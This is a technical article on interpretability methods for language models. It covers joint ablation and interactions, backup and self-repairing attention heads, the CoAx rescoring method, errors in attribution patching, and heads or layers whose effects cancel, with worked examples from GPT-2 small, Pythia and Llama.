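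Pairs can still test a claim about how a circuit works. Earlier researchers had described the first four MLP layers in the Greater-Than circuit as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it, except that MLP2 doesn't rely on MLP1. In a chain, ablating an early layer removes part of the later layer's input, so Δ should be negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all six pairs, using either an average activation or the activation from the matching corrupted prompt as the baseline:

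| Pair | Δ with average baseline | Δ with corrupted-prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

The pairs with MLP0 fit the chain, and the pair of MLP1 and MLP3 fits it weakly, but the two positive pairs don't fit. Ablating MLP1 lowers the output by 0.374 when MLP2 is intact and by 0.590 when MLP2 is already ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP2 partly compensates for MLP1 and MLP3. Two layers can be linked in a chain and also overlap in function, and Δ measures only the net effect. The small value for MLP1 and MLP3 could therefore come from a weak link or from a stronger one that overlap partly offsets.

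The decomposition also works for groups. In the IOI task, the known circuit consists of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their outputs with their values on prompts that had new names and no repetition. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the difference was not due to a few unusual prompts.

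Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44. The two separate drops therefore sum to 6.19, and the cross-interaction between the groups is −2.52. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated, and ablating them as well then raises the logit difference by 1.08.

This affects a common way of evaluating circuits, in which a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the behaviour remains. Here that test gives the drop of 1.44, which measures the effect of the other heads while the circuit is working. It can't predict their effect once the circuit is removed, which has the opposite sign.

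## Finding redundant and backup units

When one unit can replace another, ablating either alone hardly changes the output, so a ranking by single ablation puts both near the bottom, next to units that do nothing. In some cases, both units are active at once and carry the same information, and a later component needs only one of them. In others, one unit is a backup that contributes little until the other is ablated, then changes its activation to supply what is missing.

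Ablating each unit alone and then both together gives the same results for copies and backups. A further run separates them, in which the researcher ablates the first unit and freezes the second at its activation from the clean run:

| Run | Output with two active copies | Output with a primary unit and a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 1 | 1 |
| First unit ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Second unit ablated | 1 | 1 |
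| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| First ablated, second frozen | 1 | 0 |

An active copy still carries the information when frozen, but a frozen backup can't respond to the loss of the first unit. A backup must also come later in the network than the unit it replaces, because removing that unit has to change the backup's input. Active copies can be anywhere, including in the same layer.

### The backup name movers

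Researchers first found backup heads while checking a circuit they thought was nearly finished. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the IOI task in GPT-2 small backwards from the logits. They found three "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output: heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10. Other kinds of head in the circuit came in several copies, so they ablated all three name movers at once to check for others they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

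Wang and colleagues then searched the ablated model for heads with a direct effect on the logits, and called the eight strongest "backup name mover heads". Four closely resemble the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the wrong name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers guessed that these backups arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages robustness to missing parts.

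The discovery also exposed a weakness in how researchers judge circuits. If a model has two redundant paths, a circuit containing only one of them reproduces the behaviour well. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For every set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should leave the circuit and the model performing alike, so this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

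A circuit can be scored by the average logit difference when only its heads work normally. The whole model scores 3.56. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, came within 0.1 of that score, while the full circuit was 0.46 away. The smaller circuit therefore looked better until groups of heads were removed from it. The full circuit is also incomplete, since a greedy search found groups of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model left a gap of up to 3.09 between their scores.

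### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a larger, 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts. They compared the resulting drop in the top token's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit.

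For most prompts and layers, the ablation had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect the effect to be at least as large, since ablation can also damage later layers that rely on the missing output. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer's direct contribution before and after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

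Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70 per cent of the lost logit. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, its direct contribution explained 92 per cent of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

Some of this compensation comes from late MLP layers rather than backups. These layers often lower the logit of the model's top token, which McGrath and colleagues call "erasure", and they lower it less when an attention layer that was raising it is removed. By layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from reduced erasure rather than from other attention layers.

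Erasure is easy to mistake for redundancy. Suppose one unit adds 1 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Ablating the first unit also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Another unit seems to have restored 70 per cent of the first unit's contribution, although nothing has replaced it. The joint-ablation difference of +0.7 also suggests redundancy. Ablating the later unit alone distinguishes the two cases, because this raises the logit by 0.7 if the unit is erasing and has no effect if it is an idle backup.

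DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favor robustness as dropout does.

### Self-repair of single heads

Ablating a whole layer on prompts of one type is a drastic and narrow test. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single attention heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

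For each head, Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct contribution was highest. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they reject any rule such as "late heads are 70 per cent repaired". On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

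Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so nothing comes after a last-layer head except the final normaliser. If ℓ is the correct token's logit, ΔD is the change in the head's direct contribution, and the normaliser goes from Z to Z′, the logit changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{Z}{Z'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{Z}{Z'}\,\Delta D$$

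Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the ratio of the normaliser before removal to the normaliser after, Z/Z′, is above 1 and every remaining contribution grows. If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in the normaliser restores more than half the loss.

Across many layers, the normaliser restored about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, with each token's share limited to between 0 and 100 per cent. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, and in places they describe it as a share of the self-repair instead.

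They also looked for individual neurons that compensate for an ablated head. In Llama-7B, they ablated head 8 in layer 30 and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer. In over 40 per cent of the cases examined, the single most helpful neuron restored at least a tenth of the head's contribution. Many of these neurons had been erasing the head's output and did so less once it was gone. The neurons involved change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of tokens, so a fixed list of "backup neurons" for a head would be wrong on most text. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled.

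Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads may exist as part of normal computation rather than to compensate for damage. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, many layers each refine the current guess at the next token. An early component signals that a name needs copying, the first capable head copies it and marks the copying as done, and later heads that could have copied it stay inactive. Ablating the first head leaves the signal in place, so a later head responds to it. Consistent with this hypothesis, the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation, and they start copying in the IOI task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements, though Rushing and Nanda describe that evidence as anecdotal.

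### Backups in rankings of the intact model

Researchers would save a lot of work if a score computed without removing the name movers could identify their backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show why the two standard rankings fail to do this. Noising adds an interaction to the pure effect, and for the four backups that resemble name movers, this interaction is negative and lowers their score. These backups rank between 4th and 12th of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

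Ranking by the pure effect misses different heads. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repeated name or help detect it. All nine are in the top 26 when ranked by noising, but only one is when ranked by the pure effect, in 19th place, and the others rank as low as 139th. Denoising restores these heads one at a time in a prompt with no repeated name, so they have nothing to detect.

A negative interaction doesn't identify a backup either. If the four heads were backups for the name movers, each head's effect should grow when the name movers are ablated. For three of them, the effect changed by at most 0.02. One of the three, head 0 in layer 9, couldn't have responded, because it reads the residual stream before any name mover has written to it. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by the size of their direct effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown, so heads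 that were already active before the ablation could qualify.

Other backups did respond when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. The effect of head 2 in layer 10 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction score in the intact model was only −0.07. Head 2 in layer 11 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The label "backup name mover" therefore covers both heads that respond to the loss of the name movers and heads that work much the same either way.

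### Conditional Co-Ablation

Since the difference appears only after the primary units are gone, the natural approach is to remove them and score everything else again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a general method, CoAx:

1. Choose the primary set P, for instance the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, ablate each remaining head *u* alone and record how the logits change.
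3. Ablate all of P together and record the new logits.
4. With P still ablated, ablate each remaining head *u* as well and record the further change.
5. Rank the heads by how much the size of their effect grew between steps 2 and 4.

If $z_T$ is the vector of logits when the heads in T are ablated, the score is

$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = E(z_P - z_{P\cup\{u\}}) - E(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}), \qquad E(d) = \text{mean of } \sum_i p_i\,(d_i - \bar d)^2$$

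Here $d_i$ is the change in token *i*'s logit, $p_i$ is that token's probability in the clean run, and $\bar d$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The mean is over prompts. E is large when an ablation changes the relative logits of tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The method doesn't require the right answer.

Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always find a backup. Their example is an OR function of two units. While the first unit is active, the second has the same three measurements as an active unit connected to nothing. They also prove that the change in a head's effect between steps 2 and 4 equals the sum of its interactions with all nonempty subsets of P. With three primary heads, each candidate has seven such interactions, and the method measures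 only their sum.

Joint ablations show how much these interactions matter in the IOI task, where the intact logit difference on their prompts was 2.57:

| Heads set to zero | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks almost additive by itself, but ablating the groups together causes a drop nearly twice the sum of the separate drops, a joint-ablation difference of +0.63. Testing only within groups of similar-looking heads would have missed this interaction. Ablating all eleven heads still leaves about half of the logit difference, so the known backups don't fully explain the model's robustness.

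The direct contributions support the same conclusion. Ablating the name movers removed their direct contribution of 2.52, but the logit difference fell by only 0.28. The eight backups' contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39. Slightly more than half of the heads' compensation therefore came from outside the documented backups, some of it probably from the heads that normally oppose the right answer.

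CoAx separated the eight documented backups from the 133 other candidates with an AUROC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best attribution score computed on the intact model had an AUROC of 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers in the intact model did almost as well as CoAx, at 0.93. But when ablated together with the name movers, the top eight heads from that ranking reproduced the effect of ablating the documented backups less closely than CoAx's top eight did. Scoring heads by their effect after the name movers are removed, without subtracting their effect beforehand, gave 0.758, because that ranking also includes heads that already mattered. Four of the eight documented backups were in CoAx's top eight, and about six were in its top 20.

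Some of the other heads in the top eight may be backups that the original search missed. Gong and colleagues tested this by ablating the name movers and freezing CoAx's top eight at their clean outputs. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The frozen heads had therefore contributed to the repair.

CoAx needs about two forward passes per candidate on each prompt, or 283 for the 141 candidates here. With 48 prompts on one GPU, scoring every head took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B. A version that needs less compute takes the difference between gradient scores computed before and after the removal. Its AUROC was 0.911 with plain gradient times activation and 0.938 with a refined gradient method, so most of the benefit comes from comparing the two states.

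CoAx's results depend on the choice of P, the set of primary units. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the result to 0.74. Sets of three wrong heads, chosen to disturb the output as much as the name movers did, gave about 0.40. CoAx can't discover the primary units itself, and a poor choice of P gives a misleading list of backups.

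The score can also miss backups when there are several. Suppose any one of three units is enough and P contains only the first. Ablating either of the others as well still leaves one working, so both score zero. The score measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a head whose harmful effect grows can rank as highly as a backup.

The evidence outside the IOI backups is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with directly measured repair in twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of primary head. The rank correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12. They also used CoAx to pick further heads to ablate alongside the main induction heads in eight other models. Ablating these heads did more damage than ablating random ones in every model, but in three models, plain single ablation found more damaging heads. Nobody has an independent list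 of backups for those models, so the 0.941 result applies only to one well-studied circuit.

### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

Ablation can put a model in unnatural states that it was never trained to handle, so what looks like repair may be an accident of the intervention. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection to their own results, and the normaliser's effect supports it. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, setting a helpful head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit. Only the normaliser could respond to the change, so no other component had taken over the head's work.

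But the normaliser explains only part of self-repair. Gong and colleagues removed its effect from the comparison by holding every normaliser at its clean value. The documented backups still kept about 80 per cent of their growth, so rescaling had not created them. The average growth of other heads fell below zero. The AUROC rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because rescaling had been obscuring the backups.

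The result also doesn't depend on setting activations to zero. Replacing them with averages, values from other prompts, or random values with a matching mean and spread gave AUROCs between 0.961 and 0.974. Values from other prompts are a useful check because the head actually produces them, although they may still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the run.

A more direct reply comes from weakening the name movers gradually. If the backups responded only to an extreme state, they should change little until the name movers were almost gone. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter:

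| Reduction in name movers' output | Size of backups' output, relative to clean | Average further drop from ablating one backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

The response is almost linear and begins with the smallest reduction, while random heads barely responded. The backups also copy names in ordinary text. Together, these findings make a pure artefact unlikely for the IOI circuit, but they don't show how much of the noisier self-repair on general text has the same cause.

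The objection matters more for some questions than for others. A researcher explaining how the intact model produced an answer can reasonably give an idle backup a score near zero, because it contributed almost nothing. But predicting what happens after someone deletes or edits the primary units requires accounting for the backup, whether its response is a learned function or a side effect. A single score can't serve both purposes, and McGrath and colleagues leave open which component deserves the credit when one produces an effect that another would have produced in its absence.

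### Neurons that support the same fact

Some researchers who study how models store facts use the term *degenerate knowledge neurons* for different neurons that hold the same fact, so that the model can still recall it after losing some of them. The word comes from biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job. For two neurons A and B, with Y the logit of the correct answer relative to a wrong one, the claim amounts to

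$$Y(A) \approx Y(B) \approx Y(\varnothing), \qquad Y(AB) \ll Y(\varnothing)$$

so ablating either alone leaves the fact intact and ablating both removes it.

Two neurons can both have high attribution scores for a fact without being redundant, because additive neurons and the members of an AND pair can score highly too. To establish redundancy, a researcher has to ablate the neurons separately and together, and then rule out general damage by checking that the joint ablation doesn't impair recall of unrelated facts and that ablating random pairs of similarly active neurons doesn't have the same effect.

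McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect on prompts that ask for facts, which makes redundancy in factual recall plausible. But they ablated whole layers, which doesn't show that individual neurons hold duplicate copies. They also warn that neurons that perform erasure may respond to the model's own computations and have no clear meaning in terms of the input. Such a neuron's activation can change whenever a fact's logit changes, even if the neuron doesn't store the fact. The repairing neurons that Rushing and Nanda found varied so much with the text that a claim about a stored fact also needs testing on several phrasings of the fact.

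Finding candidates is harder than testing them. A researcher can test all 190 pairs of twenty candidate neurons but not every larger group, and pair tests can miss a fact stored redundantly in three neurons. Conditional rescoring helps if it is done repeatedly. The researcher removes the suspected neurons as a group, scores the rest, adds the strongest responders to the group, and repeats until the model can no longer recall the fact.

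GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, 256 times as many as it has heads. At the speed Gong and colleagues measured for heads, one full round of CoAx on these neurons would take about 24 minutes with 48 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, it would take about 45 hours. The gradient version is more practical for screening neurons because it needs only two forward and two backward passes per prompt, regardless of the number of neurons. However, Gong and colleagues validated it on heads, and their only run on MLP neurons was an implementation check with 96 groups, so any neurons it identifies still need to be tested with actual joint ablations.

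## Handling positive and negative effects that cancel

Idle units score near zero, and so do redundant ones. A unit can also score near zero because it has large effects in opposite directions, and the sum hides them. This can happen in four places, each with its own remedy:

| What cancels | Example | Is additivity violated? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit's direct and indirect effects | A neuron adds 1 to a logit, and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.9 | Only between the neuron and the later layer | Report the direct and total effects separately |
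| One unit's interactions with different partners | A neuron raises the output together with one unit and lowers it together with another | Yes | Measure the pairs, or the unit's effect in several contexts |
| Units in a group that gets a single score | One head in a layer adds 1 and another subtracts 1 | No | Score the members separately and keep the signs |
| Effects on different prompts | A neuron adds 1 on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest | No | Report the average absolute effect next to the signed average |

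Opposed interactions are the only kind of cancellation that always involves a failure of additivity. Effects from opposed units or opposed prompts can cancel even when they add perfectly, and then the only problem is that summing them loses information. The same is true of a neuron's direct and indirect effects if the neuron is the only unit under study. But if the researcher also scores the later layer and lets it recompute, ablating that layer changes the neuron's effect from 0.1 to 1, so the two interact.

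### A unit on which everything depends

Suppose the output is x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃, where all three activations are 1 and their baselines are 0. In a transformer, the first unit might open the gate of a later neuron while the second raises the gated input and the third lowers it. Ablating the first unit makes the output 0 whatever the other two do, so every effect depends on it.

The Shapley value gives the first unit half of the +1 that it produces with the second unit and half of the −1 that it produces with the third, for a total of 0. Integrated gradients also gives the first unit 0, because the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂ − x₃, which is zero all along the path. Both methods give the three units scores of 0, ½ and −½.

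Patching doesn't help. Ablating the first unit in the clean run leaves the output at 0, and so does restoring it in the baseline run. The difference between these two measurements, which gives the sum of a unit's interactions, is therefore also zero. The first unit's effect shows up only when one of its partners is missing:

| Other units active | Effect of adding the first unit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
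| Second only | +1 |
| Third only | −1 |
| Both | 0 |

Researchers who estimate Shapley values by sampling orders already measure these effects and then average them. Also averaging the absolute values takes no extra forward passes, and gives ⅓ for the first unit and ½ for each of the others. These averages show that the first unit matters, although they aren't shares of the total, which is 0. Finding which partners are involved requires measuring the pairs. The first unit's interaction is +1 with the second and −1 with the third.

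Another option is to score the edges between units instead of the units themselves. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version in which a unit's score is the sum of the absolute scores of all its edges. If two later neurons compute x₁·x₂ and x₁·x₃, the first unit's outgoing edges have effects of 1 and −1, which add 2 to its score. But if a single gated neuron computes x₁·(x₂ − x₃), patching the edge from the first unit changes nothing, so that edge adds 0. Absolute edge scores therefore reveal opposed interactions only if those interactions run through different edges.

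### How attribution patching misses cancelling effects

Attribution patching, the gradient estimate of a patch's effect, has a further problem, which is that cancellation magnifies its errors. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified this while testing the method on the Pythia language models. A unit's total effect is the sum of its direct and indirect effects:

$$I = I_{\text{direct}} + I_{\text{indirect}}$$

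The indirect effect passes through later attention and MLP layers, whose nonlinear functions make a gradient estimate less accurate. Suppose the true direct and indirect effects are 10 and −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimate overstates the magnitude of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. In general, the relative error in the total is the relative error in the indirect effect multiplied by |I_indirect| / |I|, which is 9 here.

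When a unit's positive and negative effects cancel, attribution patching ranks it at the bottom of the list, so a researcher who uses that ranking to choose which units to test with activation patching would never test it.

Kramár and colleagues proposed a remedy called GradDrop, which blocks one layer at a time so that opposed paths can't always cancel. For a model with L layers, it works as follows:

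1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, as for ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer and, in the backward pass, set the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every path that goes through the layer.
3. Multiply the remaining gradient by each unit's change in activation, and take the absolute value.
4. Repeat for every layer, add up the results for each unit, and divide by L − 1.

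For one pair of prompts, the score of unit *n* is

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_{\ell}(n)\big|$$

where $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate with layer ℓ blocked. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the unit's own layer removes its entire effect. Here is the earlier example in a model with five layers, if the unit is in layer 1 and its whole indirect effect goes through layer 3:

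| Layer blocked | Direct effect | Estimated indirect effect | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | −9.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | −9.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10 | −9.9 | 0.1 |

The absolute totals sum to 10.3, so the score is about 2.6. That is too high, but the unit will now probably rank high enough for someone to patch it. The benefit shrinks in deeper models because only one of the blocked layers makes a difference. In a 36-layer model like Pythia-12B, the same unit would score 0.38, which is better than 0.1 but still below the true value of 1.

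GradDrop adds L backward passes to attribution patching, or the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 if the researcher reuses intermediate results. For Pythia-12B, that is 36 passes, or 18.5 with reuse.

Kramár and colleagues tested it on the neurons of Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a corrupted prompt that asks for Beijing's. To check whether cancellation had caused the worst misses, they calculated each neuron's direct-effect ratio, the size of its direct effect divided by the size of its total effect. The median was 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect, but two of the neurons that GradDrop moved up the ranking most had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. For the second, the indirect effect must be at least 11.2 times the size of the total effect, so an error of about 9 per cent in estimating the indirect effect is enough to make the estimated total zero.

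A third repaired neuron had a ratio of 0. It has no direct effect, so its problem can't have been cancellation between direct and indirect effects. GradDrop may have helped because it also separates indirect paths that oppose each other. The evidence is suggestive but limited to three neurons on one pair of prompts.

Averaging over many prompts makes GradDrop less useful. Whether positive and negative effects nearly cancel usually depends on the particular prompt, so a neuron whose estimate is close to zero on one pair will probably get a reasonable estimate on others. If its estimate falls to zero on 5 pairs out of 100 and is about right on the rest, its average absolute score falls by only about 5 per cent. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop for single pairs of prompts and plain attribution patching for neurons over larger sets.

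Other corrections have appeared since. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a score that flags unreliable estimates:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Here δ is the change in a component's activation, H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, and $\hat\Delta$ is the attribution-patching estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Because the estimate is in the denominator, the score rises when positive and negative effects cancel and the estimate approaches zero, unless the curvature term shrinks too.

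Zhang and Wang found that the curvature responsible for the error comes mainly from the rest of the network. It was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They criticise the 2024 method for correcting only local curvature. That criticism applies more to the method's separate fix for attention scores than to GradDrop, which changes the gradient through whole layers. Zhang and Wang's correction adds the second-order term to the estimate. Computing that term for a component takes one forward and two backward passes, whereas patching the component takes one forward pass, so patching is simpler for a handful of neurons with doubtful estimates.

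Better estimates don't remove the cancellation. An exact patch of the unit in the example gives 1, which still hides effects of 10 and −9. A researcher can easily report the direct logit contribution next to the total effect, because computing it for all neurons takes one forward pass. Better estimates also don't make single scores predict the effect of a group, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) acknowledges of its own estimates.

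### Later layers that erase earlier output

Direct and indirect effects commonly oppose each other, partly because later layers often remove what earlier layers wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a clear case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model whose layers and heads are numbered from 0. Six of the eight attention heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to head 2 in layer 0, and together they remove 90.7 per cent of its output.

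To check that the erasing heads were responding to the early head, the researchers stopped them from reading its output through their value vectors. This raised the share of the early head's output remaining in the residual stream after layer 2 from 0.12 to 0.91. About 85 per cent of the erasure therefore depended on the erasing heads reading that output.

Direct logit contributions are misleading in such a model. If the early head's output contributes 1 to a token's logit, the erasing heads together contribute about −0.9. A ranking would show one large positive contribution and several negative ones, although almost none of the early head's output reaches the logits. The early head may still matter a great deal to the layers that read its output before the erasure, but its direct contribution doesn't measure that effect.

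Neighbouring layers also partly cancel each other in many current models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text, using cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned.

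If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first one's output. Patrawala and colleagues found that this removal is uneven, with the next layer cancelling the output one for one in some directions and reinforcing it in a smaller set. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They suggest that layers write candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones. A neuron's direct contribution could therefore include a vector that the next layer has already removed.

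Cancellation between neighbouring layers was not found in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the evidence on circuits comes from GPT-2 small, so it may understate how often this happens in other models.

The correction between neighbouring layers is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model. The second half, however, seems mainly to refine the output probabilities, according to layer-skipping experiments in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). This refinement includes suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular tokens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts these neurons in models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of these models, they tend to be in the final layers, which run only once, but in Ouro they also occur in the repeated block. A neuron in that block acts several times on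 each token, so even a score for that one neuron may be a sum of effects with opposite signs.

### Heads that lower the right answer

Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains two heads with opposing effects on the IOI task. Head 0 copies the right name to the output, and head 7 lowers that name's logit. A single score for the whole attention layer adds these effects and could make the layer look unimportant. Head 10 in layer 11 also lowers the right name's logit, and researchers call it and head 7 in layer 10 the negative name movers. A search only for units with positive effects will miss both.

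It seems odd for a model to contain heads that make it worse. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain head 7 by looking at ordinary text as well as the IOI task. They found that it carries out one operation nearly everywhere, in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love".
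2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The head's weights support this account. For 85 per cent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also replaced everything the head does, apart from these steps, with averages. What remained reproduced 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions over ordinary text, measured by KL divergence.

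In the IOI task, the copied name happens to be the right answer, so the same operation hurts performance. The head also spreads the model's probabilities more widely and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. McDougall and colleagues are unsure whether such heads form to reduce overconfidence or to counter crude copying by earlier layers.

The negative heads can also mask each other's effects. Once head 7 has suppressed a token, the model no longer predicts it strongly, so head 10 in layer 11 has less to suppress. Ablating head 7 alone makes head 10 suppress the token more, so ablating one head at a time can understate their combined effect. The same mechanism contributes to self-repair. When the heads that copy the correct name are ablated, the negative heads stop suppressing that name, which accounts for 39 per cent of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues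 measured in the IOI task.

Research on how models learn the task fits the idea that suppression counters copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models go through an early stage in which they rank the repeated, wrong name above the correct one. Heads that copy this name are already active, but the head that later suppresses it barely attends to it. Putting that head's final weights into the early model recovered 35 to 68 per cent of the model's eventual improvement. Here suppression helps because it lowers the wrong name's score. Whether a suppressing head counts as negative depends on which token the rest of the model is copying.

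### An output measure that hides negative heads

Even separate scores can miss a negative head if the output measure cannot show the answer getting worse. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* by denoising heads in the IOI task. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

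Swapping the second mention of the repeated name for the other name reduced the original answer's average probability to 0.03. A negative head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. Head 10 in layer 11 lowered it by 0.022, so it went undetected. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability was 0.0005, and both negative heads went undetected. The logit difference detected both heads in both experiments, because it can keep falling when the probability is already near zero.

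Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason. Noising has the reverse problem. If the clean model already gives the right answer a probability near 1, removing a negative head can hardly raise that probability.

### Signed and absolute averages

Head 7 also shows why averages over prompts can mislead. It lowers the right answer in the IOI task and often raises it in ordinary text, so its signed average over a mixture of the two could be close to zero. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

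$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_k I_k\right|}{\sum_k |I_k|}$$

where $I_k$ is the unit's effect on prompt pair *k*. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. They report that cancellation was frequent even within the IOI task.

To avoid missing such units, they average the absolute values of their estimates, but they define a unit's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. A unit that adds 1 on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest will rank high in the estimates but have a true contribution of zero. This mismatch wastes some forward passes on checking units like this one, but it doesn't cause the method to miss any.

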